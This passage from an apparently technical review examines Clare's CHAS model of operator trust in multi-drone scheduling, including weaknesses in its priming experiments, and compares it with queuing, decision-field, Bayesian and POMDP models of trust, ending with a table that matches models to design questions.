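Clare writes that the model's predictions for all three comment groups fell within one standard error of the gamers' measured coverage. The prediction for those who had read criticism was only just within that range, at 68.6 percent against a measured 66.0, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. A small sample makes this test easier to pass because it increases the standard error. He acknowledges that the predictions were accurate only for gamers.

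A bigger problem is that the gamers' trust did not change as the model assumed. In the simulation, criticism cuts starting trust by 23 percent. Clare reports how each group differed from the gamers who had read praise. Those differences imply that, after the practice session, gamers who had read criticism reported about 3 percent more trust than gamers who had read nothing. During the missions they reported about 8 percent less. Neither difference was significant. The model's prediction of coverage was therefore close to the observed result even though the fall in trust it assumed did not occur.

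The Psychologist describes gamers who had read criticism as starting out more skeptical than other gamers, but the trust ratings don't support that. The main difference seems to be that praise raised gamers' trust in the scheduler, by 22.8 percent compared with reading nothing. Starting trust therefore doesn't easily explain why gamers intervened more after reading criticism.

The published summaries make the evidence sound stronger than it is. Clare writes in his thesis abstract that the experiments "validated" the model's quantitative predictions. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) conclude in the abstract of *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that priming "had a substantial impact on system performance." They report the 10 percent result for gamers there, but do not mention that coverage across all participants was the same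 in all three groups.

### Simulated trust and reported trust

The ratings can also test the model's intermediate steps from perceived performance to trust. Clare compares them with the model's assumptions, but they could also be compared with the minute-by-minute values that the baseline equations give for each quantity.

In the simulation, the operator initially expects 9.8 cells per second but perceives about 2.2, a gap of 78 percent. Trust falls from 88 percent to about 40 percent in the first six minutes. Meanwhile, expectations drop by two-thirds, and the gap almost closes by the eighth minute. It reopens to about 20 percent around the twelfth minute as the unsearched ground runs out. Trust stays between about 40 and 50 percent for most of the rest of the mission.

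Operators reported much gentler changes than the simulation produced. Their trust averaged about 5.6 out of 7 after the practice session and 4.9 during the missions, declining steadily over time (p < 0.001). If 1 means no trust and 7 means complete trust, these averages are 76 and 66 percent. Their perceived performance also declined (p < 0.001). The gap between expectations and perceived performance grew slowly over the mission (p = 0.011) and reached 10 percent. Their ratings showed no sign of the huge initial gap in the simulation.

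The percentages are not strictly comparable because a rating scale and a search speed measure different things. But the shapes also differ, and the obvious cause is the fitted starting expectation of 9.8. No operator could have known such a number, and the optimizer probably settled on it because it makes trust collapse early and search tasks increase later.

The model's equation for trust is more accurate when it uses the operators' ratings as inputs. Operators reported an average gap of 7 percent. If the gap stays at that level, the equation gives trust of 67 percent, close to their average trust rating of 66 percent. This agreement depends on how the rating scale is converted to percentages, and it disappears when the groups are compared.

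| Comments read | Trust after practice | Trust during missions | Expectations | Perceived performance | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfavorable | 5.13 | 4.46 | 5.27 | 4.80 | 7.2% |
| None | 5.44 | 4.82 | 5.40 | 5.16 | 3.7% |
| Favorable | 6.19 | 5.54 | 5.96 | 5.33 | 10.5% |

In CHAS, a larger gap lowers trust. The group with the most trust in the experiment also had the largest gap, although the differences in the gap were not significant (p = 0.104). Praise raised both trust and expectations, which the model cannot represent because expectations in CHAS depend only on perceived performance.

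The effect of the comments also lasted longer than the model predicts. With the model's time constant of 410 seconds, a difference in starting trust should shrink by half in about five minutes. The difference in trust between operators who had read praise and those who had read criticism was 1.06 points after the practice session and averaged 1.08 points during the two missions.

The 12-question survey at the end found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.371), and Clare concludes from this that priming does not last. But the groups' scores were still in the expected order, at 9.3 for criticism, 14.1 for no comments and 15.3 for praise. Scores within each group varied by 13 to 15 points, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference between groups of 16.

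### Starting level or speed of adjustment

The dynamic hypothesis is that high performers reach an appropriate level of trust earlier, by starting near it or adjusting faster. To test this, Clare sorted the 96 missions by coverage, as he had done with the 2010 data. The 17 high-performing missions averaged 75.6 percent coverage, and the 15 low-performing missions averaged 49.6 percent.

Reported trust in the high-performing missions started fairly low and stayed there, while in the low-performing missions it started higher and fell until the two groups no longer differed. The change over time differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.006), but their average trust over the mission did not (p = 0.304). Clare takes this as support for the hypothesis.

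In the priming experiment, low performers adjusted their trust, while high performers hardly changed theirs. This fits the idea that good operators start at a better level of trust, but it does not support the idea that they adjust faster, which the model's fitted time constants had suggested.

Low performers may also have lost trust because they saw their coverage falling behind, in which case poor performance caused the fall in trust. Sorting missions by their outcome cannot separate these explanations. Random assignment to comments could have separated them, and in that comparison, higher or lower trust made no difference to average coverage.

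### Which assumptions survived

The experiment supports the assumption that operators can both help and hurt the search. Clare compared the missions with the "obedient" operator's mission, which covered 56.2 percent of the map. Of the 96 missions, 80 did better and 16 did worse. The best reached 85.0 percent and the worst 39.6 percent, a wider range than the model can produce with its baseline values. Because there was only one obedient mission, the exact counts of better and worse missions are uncertain.

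Operators' expectations also exceeded their perceptions (p = 0.003), as the model assumes. Their expectations changed more slowly than their perceptions, but the decline in expectations was only marginally significant (p = 0.072). A model with constant expectations, like the simpler one that Gao and colleagues fitted to the search-and-rescue data, would fit these ratings about as well.

Trust fell as the gap grew. This is consistent with the trust loop but does not show that one caused the other, because many things change steadily over a 20-minute mission. Some operators described the link, including one who wrote that trust increased when the scheduler completed its tasks on time and decreased when it did not. When Clare asked about changes in trust, 42 percent of operators reported a decrease, 17 percent an increase, 17 percent no change and 21 percent both increases and decreases.

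Another operator wrote that it was easier to just trust the scheduler when a lot was happening. In the model, workload does not directly affect how much the operator relies on the scheduler.

The experiment gave the least support to the link from trust to interventions, on which most of the model's predictions depend. Among gamers, the group with lower trust intervened more. Among the other 30 operators, the comments changed reported trust but not behavior. A model with one trust curve for all operators cannot represent both gamers and non-gamers.

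### Other evidence on priming

Researchers had tried priming before, mostly with simpler tasks. In a 2008 study by Stephen Rice and colleagues, participants who saw positive images of automation were faster and more accurate at identifying targets with an automated aid. Unlike the scheduler in OPS-USERS, that aid never made mistakes, so trusting it more could only help.

A later study, *Methods and Effects of Priming a Teloperator's Perception of Robot Capabilities* (Rea and Young, 2019), tested several ways of suggesting to people that a robot was safer or more dangerous to drive. Everyone drove the same robot. All the methods changed how people perceived it, including its speed, weight and safety. With one method, which the researchers call descriptive and tangible, collisions fell by more than 40 percent.

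This is better evidence that priming can change performance than the gamer result is, but the work is different. A driver who thinks a robot is dangerous can drive more carefully, but an OPS-USERS operator who distrusts the scheduler has no such direct remedy.

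## Other models of operator trust and when to choose them

CHAS predicts how an average operator behaves over a mission. Some alternatives predict when a person will take over from the automation. Others model the operator as a worker with a queue of tasks and give trust a minor role. Several newer models estimate an individual operator's trust as they work.

### Switching between automatic and manual control

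Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, modeled people who run an industrial process and can hand control to the automation or take it back. (Ji Gao is not the Fei Gao who studied the search-and-rescue robots.) They started from decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In that theory, a person weighing two options shifts attention between the possible outcomes, and a preference builds up until it crosses a threshold. This describes a single decision. An operator makes many, and each one affects what the operator sees next, so Gao and Lee added a belief about how capable the automation is:

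belief(n) = belief(n−1) + [capability(n−1) − belief(n−1)] / b₁, when the operator can observe the automation's capability

belief(n) = belief(n−1) + [initial belief − belief(n−1)] / b₀, when the operator cannot

trust(n) = (1 − s) × trust(n−1) + s × belief(n) + noise

preference(n) = trust(n) − self-confidence(n)

Self-confidence follows the same equations as trust, but its input is the operator's belief about their own skill at manual control. The operator switches to manual control when the preference falls below −θ and returns to automatic control when it rises above +θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode. The parameter b₁ describes how well the display shows the automation's capability. When b₁ is 1, the display shows it perfectly, and when b₁ is 100, the operator can barely notice a gradual change.

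The table follows an operator whose self-confidence stays at 0.6 and who starts with complete trust in perfectly capable automation. A fault cuts the automation's capability to 0.2, and a repair after step 5 restores it. The calculation uses b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, which Gao and Lee chose for an informative display, and omits the noise.

| Step | Observed capability | Belief | Trust | Preference | Control |
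| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.40 | automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | automatic |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 | automatic |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.29 | −0.31 | manual |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.45 | −0.15 | manual |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.77 | +0.17 | manual |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.92 | +0.32 | automatic |

At step 3 the operator trusts the automation less than their own skill but has not yet switched to manual control, and at step 8 they trust it more than their own skill but have not yet switched back.

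The return to automatic control at step 10 depends on the operator being able to see the repair while in manual control. An air traffic controller can watch a radar display without acting on it, but people can see how well a photocopier's sorting function works only by using it. When the operator can't see the repair, the belief only drifts back toward its initial value. With b₀ = 50, which Gao and Lee used, the operator in the example would take about 90 steps to return instead of five. An operator whose initial belief was 0.8 would return only because of a random fluctuation, since trust would settle just 0.2 above self-confidence. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference in visibility explains why trust in a pump controller failed to recover fully in one experiment, while participants in others went back to the automation promptly after a failure.

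OPS-USERS falls between these cases. Operators can watch the search continuously, but they see only the combined result of the scheduler's work and their own. An operator who has created many search tasks cannot tell how well the scheduler would have searched without those tasks. CHAS does not account for this and attributes any shortfall in the search to the scheduler.

### How well the switching model fits

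Gao and Lee used data from a 2002 experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran a simulated juice pasteurization plant. Each person completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. On the second and third days, increasingly large faults disrupted either the automatic or the manual control. Some participants heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise.

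The model simulated 100 operators over 28 of these trials. It accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in how operators divided their time between automatic and manual control. Correlations between simulated and reported values ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and from 0.47 to 0.86 for self-confidence. Gao and Lee attribute the 0.47 in large part to one participant whose self-confidence collapsed at the first fault.

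These figures are hard to compare with the R-squared values for CHAS, but the two models share a weakness. Gao and Lee chose several parameter values by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the experiment does not test the model's predictions. They also varied the parameters one at a time for the participants who heard the informative sound and had manual faults first.

| Change | Variance accounted for |
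| --- | --- |
| Chosen values | 79% |
| Display shows capability perfectly (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Trust follows belief at once (s = 1) | 77% |
| No initial preference for automatic control | 77% |
| Display shows almost nothing (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Very high threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |

Removing the inertia from trust worsens the fit by only two points, and removing it from belief improves the fit by one. Operators' use of the controls is therefore poor evidence that trust changes slowly. The evidence for slow change comes mainly from the trust ratings and from earlier studies, which supplied the value of 0.5 for s. The threshold matters far more than the inertia, because operators nearly always spent a whole trial in one mode.

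Anyone who rebuilds the model should also check the noise variance. The article gives it as 0.1 for the informative sound, but the threshold formula, θ = 1.9 × √(2 × variance), yields 0.27 only if 0.1 is the standard deviation.

### What CHAS shares with it

The trust rule in CHAS uses the same kind of smoothing, with s equal to the simulation step length divided by the time constant. CHAS also took its S-shaped link between trust and behavior from this line of research. Gao and Lee plotted simulated use of automatic control against trust minus self-confidence, and a logistic curve fitted the points with an R-squared of 0.97.

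CHAS does not include random noise, a threshold or the operator's self-confidence. Leaving out self-confidence is understandable, since an OPS-USERS operator cannot take manual control, but it may matter. In the priming experiment, the high reference line made operators much less confident in their own performance. In Gao and Lee's model, lower self-confidence makes people rely more on the automation. This might have canceled out the extra interventions that Clare predicted from higher expectations, although we cannot tell from the experiment whether it did.

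Gao and Lee's model also requires a single number for the automation's true capability at each moment, which is hard to supply for a team of vehicles. In the pasteurizer, that number was the size of the fault. Gao and Lee acknowledge that such a number would be difficult to estimate for a complex system and that many systems have no simple choice between automatic and manual control.

### The operator as a server

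Discrete event simulation models tasks that arrive, wait in a queue and take up some of the operator's time. Carl Nehme, working with Mary Cummings and Jacob Crandall, applied the method to people who supervise several unmanned vehicles, and his 2009 MIT thesis presents the fullest version.

According to Wang and Kosowski, these models have four building blocks:

- events, which are the tasks themselves and can come from a vehicle, the operator or the environment
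- arrival processes, which determine when events reach the operator
- service processes, which determine how long each event takes
- queuing policies, which determine what the operator does next

Some arrivals depend on earlier work. For example, a drone may not send a second image until the operator has analyzed the first. Others, such as a target that suddenly appears, occur at random, regardless of what the operator is doing. The simulation draws arrival and service times from probability distributions, typically lognormal ones fitted to experimental data, and jumps from one event to the next.

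Random timing makes tasks wait even when the operator has time to spare. Suppose tasks arrive at random every 20 seconds on average and take 10 seconds on average, with both times following exponential distributions. The operator is busy half the time, yet a task waits an average of 10 seconds before the operator starts on it. If tasks arrive every 12.5 seconds on average, the operator is busy 80 percent of the time and the average wait is 40 seconds. At 90 percent, the average wait is 90 seconds. CHAS works with smooth averages and has no queue, so it cannot produce these waits.

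Nehme's model adds a further delay when the operator is very busy or has very little to do. A penalty curve, flat in the middle and rising at both ends, determines how much longer a vehicle waits before the operator notices that it needs attention. Wang and Kosowski report that including the effect of workload corrected the predictions of an earlier version, which had overestimated performance.

The model represents trust only indirectly, through how often the simulated operator generates events such as changing a vehicle's route. The modeler raises that rate to simulate a distrustful operator. Poor vehicle performance does not change the rate, so the model cannot show trust falling during a mission or operators intervening more as a result. It also leaves out learning.

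Queueing models work well for teams of operators. In 2014, Fei Gao, Cummings and Erin Solovey simulated two operators who shared a queue of events from several robots. When the operators talked to each other, tasks took longer but errors were more likely to be corrected. Helping each other was useful when one operator had much more to do than the other, and unnecessary when the work was evenly divided and fairly predictable.

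### CHAS and the queuing model on the same missions

Clare compared CHAS with Nehme's model on the experiment with prompted replanning, but only for average utilization. With prompts every 30 seconds, CHAS overestimated utilization, and Nehme's model was closer to the recorded average. With prompts every 45 seconds, both models were slightly off but within the 95 percent confidence interval of the data. Both also predicted the drop in utilization at the longer interval.

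Nehme's model did slightly better on the question it was built for. However, utilization is essentially the number of tasks multiplied by the time each one takes. Nehme's model took both from the same experiment, so it should get the average nearly right. CHAS also had parameters fitted to these missions. Neither model predicted the workload of operators it had not seen, and two averages are too few to rank the methods.

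Clare puts more weight on what each model can represent. He lists three advantages of CHAS: it connects perception, trust, workload and performance in feedback loops, it includes trust explicitly, and it predicts continuous quantities such as area coverage. Nehme had named trust and the interaction between input variables as gaps in his own work. Clare recommends the queuing model when an operator handles separate tasks one at a time, such as identifying targets, and CHAS when performance changes continuously and feeds back on the operator.

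He also argues that CHAS makes it easier to diagnose why operators behave as they do. That claim is weaker, because two models with explicit trust variables led to different explanations of the same search-and-rescue data.

Wang and Kosowski take part of their description of the queuing approach from Cummings and Clare's 2015 article, *Holistic modelling for human-autonomous system interaction*. They add two practical differences between system dynamics and discrete event models. A system dynamics model usually needs much less data, because a discrete event model needs a whole distribution for each kind of arrival and service time. A system dynamics model also moves forward in equal time steps, as many combat simulations do, so its equations are easier to transfer to those simulations.

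The queuing model has random variation built in, but a modeler can add it to CHAS. Clare did so to answer a typical design question, how to keep half of all operators below 70 percent utilization for the whole mission. He ran random simulations with starting trust at 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, and concluded that operators would need to start at between 80 and 100 percent.

Using CHAS for a workload limit is risky, as this answer shows. Starting trust in that range meets the limit because the simulated operators rarely intervene, but the model also predicts that they will search less well. In other simulations, coverage was best with starting trust of about 25 to 50 percent, at 3.5 to 5.5 search tasks every two minutes. Both answers depend on the link from trust to interventions, which the priming experiment supported least.

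### Long missions with little to do

Clare says that CHAS would need testing and probably changes before anyone used it for long, quiet missions. *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, Fei Gao's 2016 MIT thesis, addresses the problem of low workload. People's performance can suffer when automation leaves them almost no work but regulations, or the automation's own limits, still require them to be present.

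Gao's model is called PAL, for Performance and Attention with Low-task-loading. Like CHAS, it is a system dynamics model with trust as a stock, and its data include a simulated military search mission. Wang and Kosowski, who rebuilt PAL along with CHAS, describe two main differences in its equations:

- A straight line replaces the S-shaped curve that turns interventions into search speed.
- Logistic functions replace the table that reduces the operator's contribution under overload, with one function for the benefit of more work and another for the harm.

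The straight line implies that each extra intervention helps as much as the last. This would be a poor assumption for a very active operator, but it matters less in a quiet mission, where operators seldom intervene often enough for the benefit to level off.

The separate functions for benefit and harm matter more, because CHAS cannot represent a bored operator's lapses. The structure Wang and Kosowski describe resembles Rudolph and Repenning's model of interruptions, in which more work first speeds people up and then slows them down, so a model of this kind can represent slow responses from both bored and overloaded operators.

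### Estimating one person's trust

A modeler has to set the values in each of these models before the simulated mission starts. A display that adapts to its user needs an estimate of that user's trust during the mission, and the estimate should include its uncertainty.

OPTIMo, which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015, is a dynamic Bayesian network that treats trust as a hidden state. It updates the probability of each possible level of trust as it receives new evidence, such as how well the robot has been working, whether the operator takes over, and the operator's occasional reports of trust. Xu and Dudek trained a separate model for each person in a group of roboticists supervising a robot, so each model could learn how readily that person takes over when the robot makes mistakes.

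A simpler approach represents trust with a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The estimate of trust is α / (α + β). Each robot success increases α and each failure increases β, by amounts that differ from person to person.

Suppose an operator starts with α = 6 and β = 2, which gives trust of 0.75. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 3 to β. An immediate failure lowers trust to 6/11, or 0.55. After 20 successes, trust is 26/28, or 0.93, and a failure lowers it only to 26/31, or 0.84. A longer record therefore makes trust more stable. In CHAS, the length of the record does not matter, because trust always closes the same share of the gap to its target in a given time.

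Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang tested a model of this kind on data from 39 people, each of whom worked with four simulated drones on a surveillance mission. Its predictions of a person's trust rating were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo, Yang and Cong Shi later extended the model to teams in which people also learn about a robot from each other, and tested it with 15 pairs of people, each pair working with two drones.

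These drone tasks are closer to the operator's situation in OPS-USERS than a pasteurizer is, and the accuracy is good. But the drones either succeeded or failed at each step, and participants rated their trust repeatedly, whereas a schedule for four vehicles has no clear moment of success or failure. A designer would have to define one, perhaps by whether the search met some standard in the last two minutes, and would then face the problem of what the operator expects again.

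An estimate of trust is useful only if the system can act on it. A partially observable Markov decision process is a method for choosing actions when part of the situation, here trust, is hidden. Min Chen and colleagues used one in 2018 for a robot that cleared a table with a person, who could let the robot go ahead or step in. The robot chose actions based on how each would affect the person's trust and how that trust would affect the person's next response. They tested the method with 201 people online and 20 people working with a real robot. The person and robot together performed better with this method than when the robot ignored trust, but maximizing trust did not always give the best performance.

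### Keeping trust within a range

Some control engineers build a trust equation into the scheduler. *Mutual Trust Based Scheduling for (Semi)autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2015 conference paper by Wang, Shi and colleagues, gives each vehicle a trust value that depends on the previous trust value, the vehicle's current and previous performance, and its fault rate. A matching equation models how far each vehicle "trusts" the operator, meaning how readily it accepts commands.

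The operator can control only one vehicle at a time. The algorithm picks the vehicle closest to a limit of its desired trust range, and adjusts how long the operator spends on each vehicle to keep all of them within range. It also models the operator's performance as a curve that peaks at a utilization set by task difficulty. In the simulation, the peak is at 80 percent utilization, while CHAS starts to reduce the operator's effectiveness at 70 percent.

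The algorithm was tested only in a computer simulation with three vehicles and no human participants. The simulation shows that the algorithm can keep the equations within their limits, but not that human trust follows those equations. With the coefficients as printed, trust in a vehicle falls when its performance improves, the opposite of what the other models assume. This lets the algorithm reduce excessive trust through manual control, which improves a vehicle's performance in the model, but it is doubtful that people's trust works this way. The method also assumes that the operator will follow instructions about which vehicle to control, and OPS-USERS does not allow control of single vehicles.

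### Matching the model to the question

Designers can use cognitive modeling methods such as GOMS and ACT-R to predict how long a trained user takes on a task much shorter than a mission, such as comparing two schedules on a new display. These methods break the task into small steps of seeing, remembering and clicking. Clare decided against them for CHAS because they predict the speed of expert users well but often leave out differences between people, fatigue, mistakes and earlier experience with automation.

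The hardest question in the table is when a particular operator will next replan. CHAS gives only an average rate. An estimator trained on one person's actions suits the question better, but the tests described above measured trust ratings or the choice to take over, not replanning.

| Design question | Model type | Data needed | Main caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What will average workload be over a mission? | Discrete event simulation | Arrival and service times for each kind of task | Accurate averages are nearly guaranteed when the inputs come from the same missions |
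| How long will tasks wait, and should two operators share them? | Discrete event simulation | The same, plus rules for choosing the next task | Trust does not respond to performance |
| How might a change in training or displays affect coverage and replanning over a mission? | System dynamics (CHAS) | Average behavior over time from an existing system, ideally with trust ratings | The link from trust to interventions has weak support |
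| What happens to performance in a long, quiet mission? | System dynamics (PAL) | Long missions with low workload | Fitted values may not transfer to other systems |
| Will people go back to the automation after a fault? | Extended decision field theory | Record of faults, choices of control mode and trust ratings | Needs a clear choice between automatic and manual control |
| When will this operator next replan? | Probabilistic estimator trained on that operator | The operator's own actions and the situations that led to them | Needs a new test on replanning |
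| How should a display adapt to one operator's trust? | Beta-distribution model or OPTIMo | Repeated trust ratings, with a record of successes and failures | Schedules have no clear successes or failures |
| Which action should the system take, given the operator's likely trust? | Partially observable Markov decision process | How people respond to each action at different levels of trust | Higher trust is not always the right goal |
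| How long does a trained user take for one step on the display? | Cognitive model (GOMS or ACT-R) | A detailed breakdown of the step | Often leaves out errors and differences between people |
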